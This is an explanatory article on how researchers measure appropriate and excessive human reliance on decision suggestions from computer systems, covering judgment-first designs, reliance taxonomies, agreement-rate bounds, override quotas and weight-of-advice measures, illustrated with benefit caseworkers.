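# Measuring appropriate and excessive reliance on decision suggestions

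## What does it mean to rely on a suggestion, and when is reliance excessive?

Reliance on a decision suggestion is how far a person making a decision follows an answer offered by a computer system. The suggestion may be a yes or no, a risk score, a sum of money or a finished letter. The reviewer is the person who sees the suggestion and makes or signs the final decision, such as a caseworker, doctor or loan officer. Reviewers can go wrong by accepting a bad suggestion or rejecting a good one, and psychologists, engineers and computer scientists try to measure how often each happens. Most of these researchers write about "AI advice", but the same questions arise with any system that offers an answer, including old-fashioned scoring rules.

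### One decision and four records

Suppose a caseworker is deciding whether a household qualifies for a housing allowance. She reads the file and would grant the allowance. The system suggests refusing because it treats a one-off payment as regular income. She refuses, and months later an appeal panel reviews the same file and finds that the household qualified.

A record of this case could include four things: her initial judgment (grant), the suggestion (refuse), her final decision (refuse) and the reference answer (grant), which is the answer that whoever scores the decision treats as correct. Together, they show that she was right at first and that the suggestion led her to make a mistake.

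Without a record of her initial judgment, her case looks the same as that of a colleague who would have refused anyway and whom the system failed to stop. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because the advice led a competent person to abandon the right answer, whereas the colleague could not have found it alone. Without the reference answer, nobody can tell whether she gave way to an error or accepted a correction. An office that keeps only the suggestion and the final decision knows only that the two match.

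Reference answers are also easier to get in a laboratory. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, and the researchers knew which reviews were fake because paid writers had made them up for an earlier dataset. A benefits office has appeal panels and second readers to check its decisions, but they can be wrong too.

### Judgment first or suggestion first

Psychologists had a way to record the initial judgment long before computers gave much advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes how they have studied advice-taking for decades using the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, has a question to answer. An advisor offers an opinion, and the judge, who stays responsible for the outcome, gives the final answer. The standard experiment on AI advice replaces the advisor with a computer program. This line of work began growing rapidly around 2020, according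 to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

In a judgment-first procedure, the reviewer commits to an answer before the suggestion appears. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this procedure in every trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again. Comparing the two predictions shows what the participant did with the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues sketch a variant in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), in which people work through all twenty cases alone and then repeat them with the AI's recommendations.

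In the suggestion-first procedure, the reviewer sees the suggestion from the start and decides once. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this as a simple but common pattern in which a case arrives, the system recommends, the person decides, and the result comes back. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, wrote that current practice makes algorithmic advice a constant element of the decision process, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the recommend-then-decide arrangement the dominant way of deploying predictive AI beside experts. These are researchers' descriptions, and a count of actual offices would be better evidence. The pattern is probably common because judgment-first review requires a full assessment of every case before the suggestion can save any work. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload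 among the reasons people rely on a system, and an office that bought one to clear a backlog is unlikely to want its reviewers to decide every case twice.

If a reviewer accepts a correct suggestion, she may have recognised that it was correct, or she may already have thought the same. Schemmer and colleagues argue that researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record her initial judgment, before she sees the suggestion. In an experiment, the extra minute this takes matters little, and the initial judgment is what researchers most want to know.

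Recording a judgment before seeing the suggestion may change how a reviewer relies on it. A reviewer who judges first has studied the case and taken a position, while one who sees the suggestion first may never form her own view. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that an AI's explanations can anchor people who see them before reaching their own decision. So a rate from a judgment-first experiment may not hold in an office where reviewers see the suggestion first, and it could well make that office's reliance look more appropriate than it is.

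### Trust and reliance

A reviewer's trust in a system is distinct from her reliance on its suggestions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not determine. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but do not have time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts his bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is his best option. One can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice.

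*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated with how much they followed its advice at r = 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in following. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes other mismatches, including a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. An agency that asks its staff whether they trust a system will therefore learn rather little about whether they check its advice.

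The idea that people can rely on a system too much or too little comes from research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Lee and See made "appropriate reliance" the goal of design, but Schemmer and colleagues point out that they gave examples of inappropriate reliance without explicitly defining appropriate reliance.

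### Eight ways a case can go

Later researchers supplied several definitions, which Raees and Papangelis sorted in an April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 of the 729 results, all peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance, or its failures, from what people did. They classified the definitions in these experiments as traditional (ten studies), appropriateness (ten) or dominance (two).

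If the initial judgment, the suggestion and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight combinations. The review labels them as follows.

| Initial judgment | Suggestion | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
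| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
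| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

The housing case is the fifth row: right, wrong, wrong.

This definition ignores the initial judgment, so the traditional labels in the top half of the table repeat in the bottom half, and the definition works with suggestion-first data. It also counts every right final decision as appropriate reliance, so where only two answers are possible, "appropriate reliance" is the same as accuracy. This can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and it warns against interpreting the gain as evidence that they did.

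Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriateness drops the four rows in which the initial judgment and the suggestion were both right or both wrong. In a yes-or-no case, the suggestion in these rows confirms what the reviewer already thought, and if her final answer also agrees, nobody can observe whether she relied on the system or on herself. In two of the dropped rows, the reviewer abandons an answer that the system has just confirmed, which should be rare. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a trial with ten students in which none did so, and its main experiment then showed advice only to people who disagreed with it. The four remaining rows yield two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to a correct suggestion after a wrong initial judgment, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct initial judgment when the suggestion is wrong.

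Dropping the confirmation rows leaves out cases where the caseworker and the system make the same mistake. In these cases the household still goes without its allowance, and the suggestion may have contributed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less. A reviewer who doubted her first answer might have gone back to the file if the system had not suggested the same answer.

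The dominance definition, which the review credits to Federico Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all eight rows and distinguishes them by whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful. It uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" when a reviewer drops a wrong answer for a right suggestion, even though most people would want her to do so.

All three schemes are harder to apply when the decision is an amount of money. If the suggested award is wrong and the caseworker replaces it with a different wrong figure, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional definition in the first and fifth rows, even though she rejected the suggestion. Fok and Weld use the same definition in words (accept when correct, reject when incorrect) and observe that it would count such a rejection as appropriate. A reviewer can also gain by following a wrong suggestion if it is less wrong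 than her own figure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) treats this as correct reliance in its numerical estimation task.

Even within the review, "over-reliance" has two meanings. In the table, it covers every wrong final decision that follows a wrong suggestion. The formula in the appendix counts only the cases where advice turned an initially correct decision into an incorrect one, and divides them by all cases where the person and the suggestion initially disagreed. Suppose someone accepts twenty wrong suggestions in yes-or-no cases, and would have made the same mistake alone in twelve of them. The table's definition counts all twenty as over-reliance, while the formula counts only the eight she would have decided correctly alone.

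### What the 22 studies measured, and on whom

The review also counted how many studies used each measure. The last column below adds the records that each one needs.

| Measure | Studies | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final decision | 16 | final decision, reference answer |
| Over-reliance (as in the table above) | 13 | suggestion, final decision, reference answer |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | all four |
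| Relative self-reliance | 9 | all four |
| Agreement rate | 8 | suggestion, final decision |
| Switch rate | 8 | initial judgment, suggestion, final decision |
| Under-reliance | 8 | suggestion, final decision, reference answer |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | all four |
| Effect of the suggestions on accuracy | about 5 | decisions with and without suggestions, reference answer |
| Weight of advice | 1 | initial judgment, suggestion, final decision |

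The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the suggestion, and the switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the suggestion. The review's text counts eight studies that use the switch rate, but its appendix lists seven. Weight of advice applies to numerical judgments and is how far the reviewer moved towards the suggestion, as a fraction of the initial gap between the two. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts probably understate how common those simpler measures are in the field.

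Twenty of the 22 studies used a judgment-first or similar multi-step procedure. Four used a suggestion-first procedure, including two that used both. Twenty studies used lay participants, mostly crowd workers recruited online and paid for short tasks, with an average of about 309 people per study. The tasks included solving mazes and identifying birds, and seven studies simulated the AI system. These studies are weak evidence of what a caseworker who handles hundreds of files a month would do, because she knows the rules far better than a crowd worker does and has other cases waiting.

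### Judging the outcome or judging the choice

The competing labels reflect a disagreement about what makes reliance excessive. Ibrahim and colleagues propose to define overreliance by its result, as relying on a language model and not achieving the desired outcome. Anyone with a reference answer can apply such a test, and it counts the harm to a household that wrongly loses its allowance, however sensible the caseworker's reasons were. Fok and Weld object that this judgment comes too late to guide anyone and depends on luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical on paper and carry the same suggestion, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the suggestion would then count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would ask whether the reviewer could expect the system to do better than she would. If people get a task right 60 per cent of the time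 and the system 99.999 per cent, an unsure reviewer should follow the system, and she was right to do so even in the rare case where it fails. Guo and colleagues also reject the correctness-based definition, arguing that it leads to contradictions, and offer a formal account of reasonable reliance. But what a reviewer could expect depends on what she knew, or should have known. If only the system's track record counts, a caseworker could accept every suggestion from a better-than-human system without opening a file, and nobody could call that excessive. If the contents of the file count too, someone has to decide how closely she ought to have read it.

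## Why is frequent agreement with an accurate system not overreliance in itself?

Suppose a system answers yes or no in 1,000 benefit cases and is right in 950 of them. Three caseworkers each review all 1,000. Caseworker A accepts every suggestion. Caseworker B overrides 50 suggestions, of which 40 were wrong and 10 were correct. Caseworker C also overrides 50, but 48 of those suggestions were correct.

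| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 950 | 940 | 902 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Correct suggestions overridden | 0 | 10 | 48 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Final decisions that are right | 95% | 98% | 90.4% |

B and C agree with the system equally often, but B makes 30 more correct decisions than the system would alone, and C makes 46 fewer. Someone who looked only at agreement rates would probably worry most about A, whose decisions are better than C's even though she may never have opened a file.

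C's record is close to what chance would produce. If she had picked her 50 overrides at random, she would on average have overridden 2.5 wrong suggestions and 47.5 correct ones. She disagrees often enough to look independent, but has almost no idea which suggestions to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, whereas random intervention would have been equally likely on all of them.

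### From agreement to accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the arithmetic behind such cases. They sort decisions into the four groups in the top rows of the table and express each group as a share of all decisions. Three identities follow:

- agreement rate = correct suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions accepted
- system accuracy = correct suggestions accepted + correct suggestions overridden
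- final accuracy = correct suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions overridden

The identity for final accuracy holds because there are only two possible answers, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with a right "no". Subtracting system accuracy from final accuracy gives the reviewer's contribution:

- final accuracy − system accuracy = wrong suggestions overridden − correct suggestions overridden

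A reviewer improves or worsens the results only when she overrides a suggestion. The agreement rate determines how many suggestions she overrides, but not how many of those were wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten decisions. The system is right in seven, and the reviewer agrees with seven suggestions and overrides three. If all three overrides fall on wrong suggestions, all ten final decisions are right. Each time she overrides a correct suggestion instead of a wrong one, two fewer final decisions are right, because she accepts an error and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Her final accuracy can therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. With many cases, a system accuracy of 70% and an agreement rate of 70% are compatible with any final accuracy from 40% to 100%.

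The same reasoning gives the range for any system that is right more than half the time. The best result comes from overriding wrong suggestions until none are left, and the worst from overriding correct ones. With *s* for system accuracy and *a* for the agreement rate, both in per cent, the limits are:

| Agreement rate | Lowest final accuracy | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| above *s* | *a* + *s* − 100 | 100 + *s* − *a* |
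| above 100 − *s*, up to *s* | *a* + *s* − 100 | 100 − *s* + *a* |
| 100 − *s* or below | 100 − *s* − *a* | 100 − *s* + *a* |

For B and C, whose agreement rate and system accuracy are both 95%, the accuracy of the final decisions can range from 90% to 100%. This range is much narrower than in the ten-decision example because a more accurate system leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct, but ten percentage points is still a hundred households. Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance by where the result falls in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.04. A has no score because a reviewer who never overrides the system can get only one result.

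They also calculate how often a reviewer who cannot tell correct suggestions from wrong ones would be right. If the system is 70% accurate and she agrees with it 70% of the time, she would accept correct suggestions in 49% of cases and override wrong ones in 9%, so 58% of her final decisions would be right. On average she cannot be more accurate than the system, and she does better the more often she agrees with it, so her best policy is to accept every suggestion, as A does.

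Luck can hide this in a small sample. A reviewer who chose her three overrides at random in the ten-decision example would still have an 18.3% chance of getting more answers right than the system.

### What agreement alone can prove

An agency that knows the system's accuracy can sometimes show from the agreement rate that errors went through. Subtracting system accuracy from the agreement rate gives:

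- wrong suggestions accepted = agreement rate − system accuracy + correct suggestions overridden

The last term cannot be negative. The share of cases with an accepted error is therefore at least the agreement rate minus system accuracy.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, 950 of them correct, and a reviewer accepts 990. She accepts at least 40 of the system's 50 errors even if all ten of her overrides are justified, and all 50 if none are.

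At an agreement rate of 95% or below, the bound is zero or negative, so the rate alone doesn't show that the reviewer accepted any errors. B accepted 10 errors and C accepted 48, but a perfect reviewer with the same agreement rate would have accepted none. A reviewer who agrees less than 95% of the time must, however, have rejected some correct suggestions. At 80% agreement, she must have overridden at least 150 of them.

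The actual number of accepted errors can be far above the minimum. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the system was right 67.4% of the time and participants who saw static explanations agreed with it 85.9% of the time. These participants must have accepted an error in at least 18.5% of cases. They did so in 28.5%, because they also overrode correct suggestions in 10%. In the baseline condition of an experiment on fairness, agreement (59.6%) was barely above system accuracy (57.1%), so the minimum was only 2.5%, but participants accepted errors in 21.5% of cases.

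Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling reliance excessive when the agreement rate exceeds the system's accuracy, and insufficient when it falls below it. This is better than judging the agreement rate alone, but it still misclassifies some people. By this definition, C relies neither too much nor too little, although she accepted 48 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who overrode 40 of the wrong suggestions and nothing else would count as over-relying because her 96% agreement rate exceeds the system's 95% accuracy, even though 99% of her decisions would be right.

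### Agreement without influence

Suppose a fourth caseworker, who is right 90% of the time, decides the same 1,000 cases without ever seeing the suggestions. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, both are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Each case has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they give the same answer. She therefore matches the system in 86% of cases without relying on it in any of them.

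Two accurate deciders will agree on many images whether or not they work in the same way. When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compare people with image-recognition systems in *Beyond accuracy*, they therefore calculate how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone. By this calculation, two independent deciders who are each right 95% of the time agree in 90.5% of cases.

The 86% figure assumes that the system's mistakes and the caseworker's are unrelated, but they may overlap because some files are hard for everyone. If the system's 50 errors all fell among the caseworker's 100, the two would disagree in only 50 cases and match in 95%. If they never erred on the same file, they would match in 85%. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) found that people tended to misjudge the same images as one another, but that in two of three experiments people and machines shared hardly more errors than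 expected by chance. Some newer systems make errors more like people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on recognising silhouettes and found four that were more accurate than the human observers and whose errors matched the observers' about as closely as the observers' errors matched one another's. An office therefore cannot assume that its own system and staff make unrelated mistakes.

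Cohen's kappa is a common correction for agreement that would occur anyway. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent deciders from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two deciders are equally accurate, and one copies some of the other's answers and decides the rest independently, kappa equals the share copied. For two deciders who are each right 95% of the time and agree in 95% of cases, kappa is (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.47. An office would see this value if its reviewer copied 47% of her answers from the system, but it might also see it if she copied none and the same files were hard for both her and the system. Even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide in simulations by Klein and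 colleagues.

Agreement can be high enough to show that the suggestions changed some of a person's decisions. If a caseworker working alone would be right in 90% of 1,000 cases, she would make 100 mistakes. If the system makes 50, the two would disagree on at least 50 cases. If she agrees with 99% of the suggestions after reviewing them, she disagrees on only 10, so the suggestions must have changed some of her decisions. Those changes could well have made her more accurate, since the system is right more often than she is.

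### Why an override quota can backfire

An agency worried about reviewer A might require every reviewer to override at least 10% of suggestions. Each reviewer must then override at least 100 of the 1,000 suggestions, but only 50 are wrong. Even a perfect reviewer would have to reject 50 correct ones, so she would get 95% of decisions right, the same as the system without her. A corollary in Schoeffer and colleagues' paper implies that any quota more than twice the system's error rate guarantees a worse result than having no reviewer.

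The 10% quota would hurt B. She already overrides the suggestions she thinks are wrong, so to meet the quota she would have to override 50 of the 950 suggestions she had accepted, and only 10 of those 950 are wrong. If she picked the 50 at random, her final accuracy would fall from 98% to about 93%.

A 5% quota leaves room for a good reviewer to help, but reviewer A could meet it without opening a file. Overriding 50 suggestions at random would lower her final accuracy from 95% to 90.5%, adding 45 wrong decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an override in a yes-or-no case helps on average only when the suggestion is more likely to be wrong than right. A randomly chosen suggestion from this system has a 5% chance of being wrong, so she needs good evidence about the particular file to override it, which a quota does not provide.

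The best argument for a quota is that it might make A start reading. If she became as good as B, the office would make 30 more correct decisions in every 1,000. But C already meets a 5% quota, and the quota gives her no reason to choose her overrides better.

Research on voluntary overrides gives some reason to doubt that more overrides would help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These results rest on statistical inference, because researchers cannot observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests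 for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to hire against the test recommendations made worse hires on average.

Neither study tested a quota. Forced overrides would probably be worse than voluntary ones, since reviewers presumably start with the suggestions they doubt most.

Other evidence is more favorable to human judgment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, found suggestive evidence that students did better because of advisers' discretionary contributions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites evidence from 62 judges that those who outperform an algorithm may be better at identifying relevant information it lacks. An agency with such reviewers would want them to override the system when they have relevant information it lacks, however often that happens.

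Some standards instead cap overrides. Models for Change's *Berks County Pennsylvania Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* cites a recommended maximum of 15 to 20% for overrides that detain young people whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative to detention. A cap can also force mistakes. If the scores were wrong for 30% of these young people, a reviewer who could override only 20% would have to accept errors in at least 10% of cases.

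### Why very high agreement still deserves a look

A may have read every file and found nothing to change, or she may have read none. Neither is reassuring, because 50 of the suggestions were wrong and, by the bound, she accepted them all.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to spot a careless reviewer from agreement rates. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with 99% of its suggestions and someone who signs everything agrees with 100%. In a month with 100 cases, that is a difference of about one override. Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert, so they may sign without reading. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because almost all the outputs they check are correct.

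Raees and Papangelis argue that accepting everything from an accurate system is inappropriate even if it improves performance, because the user is merely complying. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly warns in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time but can show what she checked would not fit this description. The passage predates a 2025 reform of UK data protection law, and the regulator's more recent *ADM impact assessment* acknowledges a need for clearer expectations about meaningful human involvement.

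High agreement is therefore a good reason to check some of the reviewer's files and estimate how many wrong suggestions she accepts, but not a good reason to discipline her before that check.

### The accuracy figure has to be current

The bound on accepted errors is only as accurate as the estimate of system accuracy. Suppose the agency estimated 95% by auditing 400 randomly chosen files. From sampling error alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 97%, so at 99% agreement the minimum number of accepted errors in 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 20 to 60. The number of errors also varies from batch to batch. A system that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of making no errors in a batch of 20 cases, and a reviewer who agreed with all 20 suggestions in an error-free batch would have missed nothing.

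Accuracy also changes with the kinds of cases that come in. The ICO notes that even highly accurate machine-learning systems can fail people whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the system is wrong about 40 of them but only 10 of the other 800. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If 400 of the next 1,000 applicants are self-employed and each group's error rate stays the same, overall accuracy falls to about 91%. An agency that saw 95% agreement and still used the old accuracy figure would calculate a minimum of zero accepted errors, when at least 37 had been accepted.

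Calculating the bound separately for each group can reveal errors that don't show up in the overall figure. If the reviewer agrees with 95% of suggestions in both groups of the original 1,000 applicants, the overall bound is zero. But she accepted 190 suggestions about self-employed applicants, and only 160 of all the suggestions about them were correct, so she must have accepted at least 30 incorrect ones.

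The agency also needs reference answers that do not come from the decisions under review. If it treats its reviewers' final decisions as correct, the system's measured accuracy will always equal the agreement rate, and the bound will be zero even for a reviewer who accepts every suggestion.

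## What does weight of advice measure, and what weight would be right?

A caseworker who sets weekly care hours can accept part of a suggestion. Suppose she assesses a client at 20 hours, the system suggests 30, and she awards 28. An agreement rate would count her decision as an override, although she moved most of the way to the system's figure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that of the usual measures of reliance, only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates like this one. The formula is:

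- weight of advice = (final decision − initial judgment) / (suggestion − initial judgment)

Here the weight of advice is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.8. Her award is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the suggestion and 20% on her own assessment. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the suggestion.

The formula for weight of advice contains no reference answer, so it measures how far a caseworker moved toward the suggestion, not whether she should have. It also treats the whole change as an effect of the suggestion, though a caseworker who looks at a file twice may notice something she missed and raise her figure without any help. A comparison group that judges each case twice without seeing a suggestion would show how often this happens.

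### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the caseworker awards 18 hours, she has moved away from the suggestion and the weight is −0.2. If she awards 33, the weight is 1.3. She might do this if the suggestion of 30 convinced her that she had badly underestimated the client's needs.

If the system also suggests 20 hours, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to drop such cases, even though the suggestion may have made the caseworker more confident and stopped her from looking further. A few cases where the suggestion is close to 20 can also change an average weight a lot. If the system suggests 21 hours, an award of 22 gives a weight of 2 and an award of 19 gives −1. Each extra hour awarded changes the weight by 1, whereas with a suggestion of 30 it changes the weight by only 0.1.

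Researchers usually respond by excluding small gaps, truncating the weights (setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1), or both. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, did both in an experiment where 69 people played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of grant applications. When they tried other cut-offs, with and without truncation, the average weight on advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI stayed at 0.38 or 0.39, and the weight on advice from a human expert stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. These choices would probably matter more in an office where experienced staff and a good system often give estimates within an hour of each other.

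Truncation can also make random changes look like reliance. Suppose three caseworkers reconsider their figures while ignoring the suggestion, and their weights are −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The average is 0, but after truncation it is 0.2. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, acknowledge this bias but think it is generally small because most final estimates fall between the initial estimate and the advice.

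### How far people usually move

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 average weights from judge-advisor experiments with numerical questions, covering 129 independent datasets and 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. The average was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Psychologists call the tendency to give one's own estimate too much weight *egocentric discounting*, and they usually measure it against a benchmark of 50%.

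The type of question also mattered. When the adviser's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts. Questions about care hours are probably closer to the second kind.

The 39% average is a poor benchmark for an agency's own staff. Average weights varied widely between and within studies, and the meta-analysis's variance estimates imply that most would fall between about 7% and 71%. The true mean may also be lower than 39%, because there were signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. The literature search ended in February 2020, before most of the research on AI advice. Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the averages, so their analysis is weak evidence on whether people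 give more weight to better advice.

### Why an average of 0.4 may describe nobody

Three offices could all report an average weight of 0.4 while their caseworkers behave quite differently.

| Office | Keep own figure | Adopt suggestion | Compromise | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0% | 0% | 100%, with a weight of 0.4 | 0.4 |
| East | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| South | 40% | 20% | 40%, with a weight of 0.5 | 0.4 |

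The North office is the only one where anyone moves 40% of the way toward the suggestion. In the East office, when a suggestion differs from the caseworker's own figure, the caseworker accepts it unaltered 40% of the time, which a manager worried about rubber-stamping would want to know.

Real data look more like the South office. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend to either choose one of the two figures or average them. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that across Soll and Larrick's four experiments, people chose one figure in close to half of cases, averaged in about a fifth, and compromised with unequal weights in most of the rest.

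Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turn this pattern into a two-stage model. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only someone who compromises goes on to the second stage and decides how far to move. The average weight is then:

- average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average weight

For the South office, this is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model estimates the two stages separately, so a researcher can see whether the average changed because more people adopted the advice or because people made larger compromises.

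Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier studies and found peaks at 0, at 1 and in between in each. One was Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), which had found that lay people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The reanalysis traced this to the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's figure outright. Those who compromised did not move noticeably further towards an algorithm's figure than towards a person's. By contrast, *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* found that Chinese participants relied on advice more than German participants because they averaged more often. An increase in average weight could thus mean that staff are copying more or combining the two figures more, and an agency would probably respond to these differently.

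The largest body of evidence comes from *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues that applied the two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was relatively rare, but studies and participants varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. These findings are compatible with Soll and Larrick's results. If half of people choose one figure, some keeping their own and others adopting the advice, compromise can still be the most common of the three responses.

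Himmelstein and Budescu describe declining or adopting advice as a low-effort decision and compromising as a high-effort one. That is an interpretation, and it may not hold in an office. One caseworker can spend an hour on a file and conclude that the system's suggestion of 30 hours is exactly right, while another splits the difference in five seconds because compromising looks diligent.

### Estimating the weight by regression

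Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2023), in *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose estimating the weight with a regression instead of calculating a ratio for each case. The model is:

- final decision = *w* × suggestion + (1 − *w*) × initial judgment + error

The weight *w* has an overall average, an adjustment for each person and an adjustment for each task. The adjustments help to distinguish a caseworker who follows most suggestions from a type of case in which everyone follows them. The weight can also depend on factors such as expertise or the source of the advice. Estimating it this way doesn't require dividing by the gap between the suggestion and the initial judgment, so small gaps don't distort the estimate. A case with no gap adds no information about the weight.

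A regression, unlike the ratio, can also estimate separate weights for more than one adviser. If a caseworker sees the official suggestion and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion, the ratio would count any change the chatbot caused in the caseworker's estimate as the official system's influence. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants figures from two AI advisers at once, the fitted weights were 0.37 and 0.28 on the advisers and 0.35 on the participant's own forecast.

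The drawback is that the regression estimate can differ a lot from the average ratio, because large gaps have more influence on it. In its simplest form, with one weight of advice for everyone, the regression estimate is an average of the individual ratios, each weighted by the square of its gap. Suppose a caseworker keeps her own figure when the system's differs by 2 hours and moves 80% of the way to the system's figure when it differs by 10. Her average ratio is 0.4, but the regression gives (4 × 0 + 100 × 0.8) / 104, or about 0.77.

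Liu and Sinchaisri calculated both for nearly the same rounds of their experiment.

| Label on the advice | Regression weight | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Participants' reliance on the city's AI ranked highest when calculated by regression but lowest when calculated by the average ratio. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty and each label came with different tasks. But anyone comparing a published weight with an office's own figure needs to know how each was calculated.

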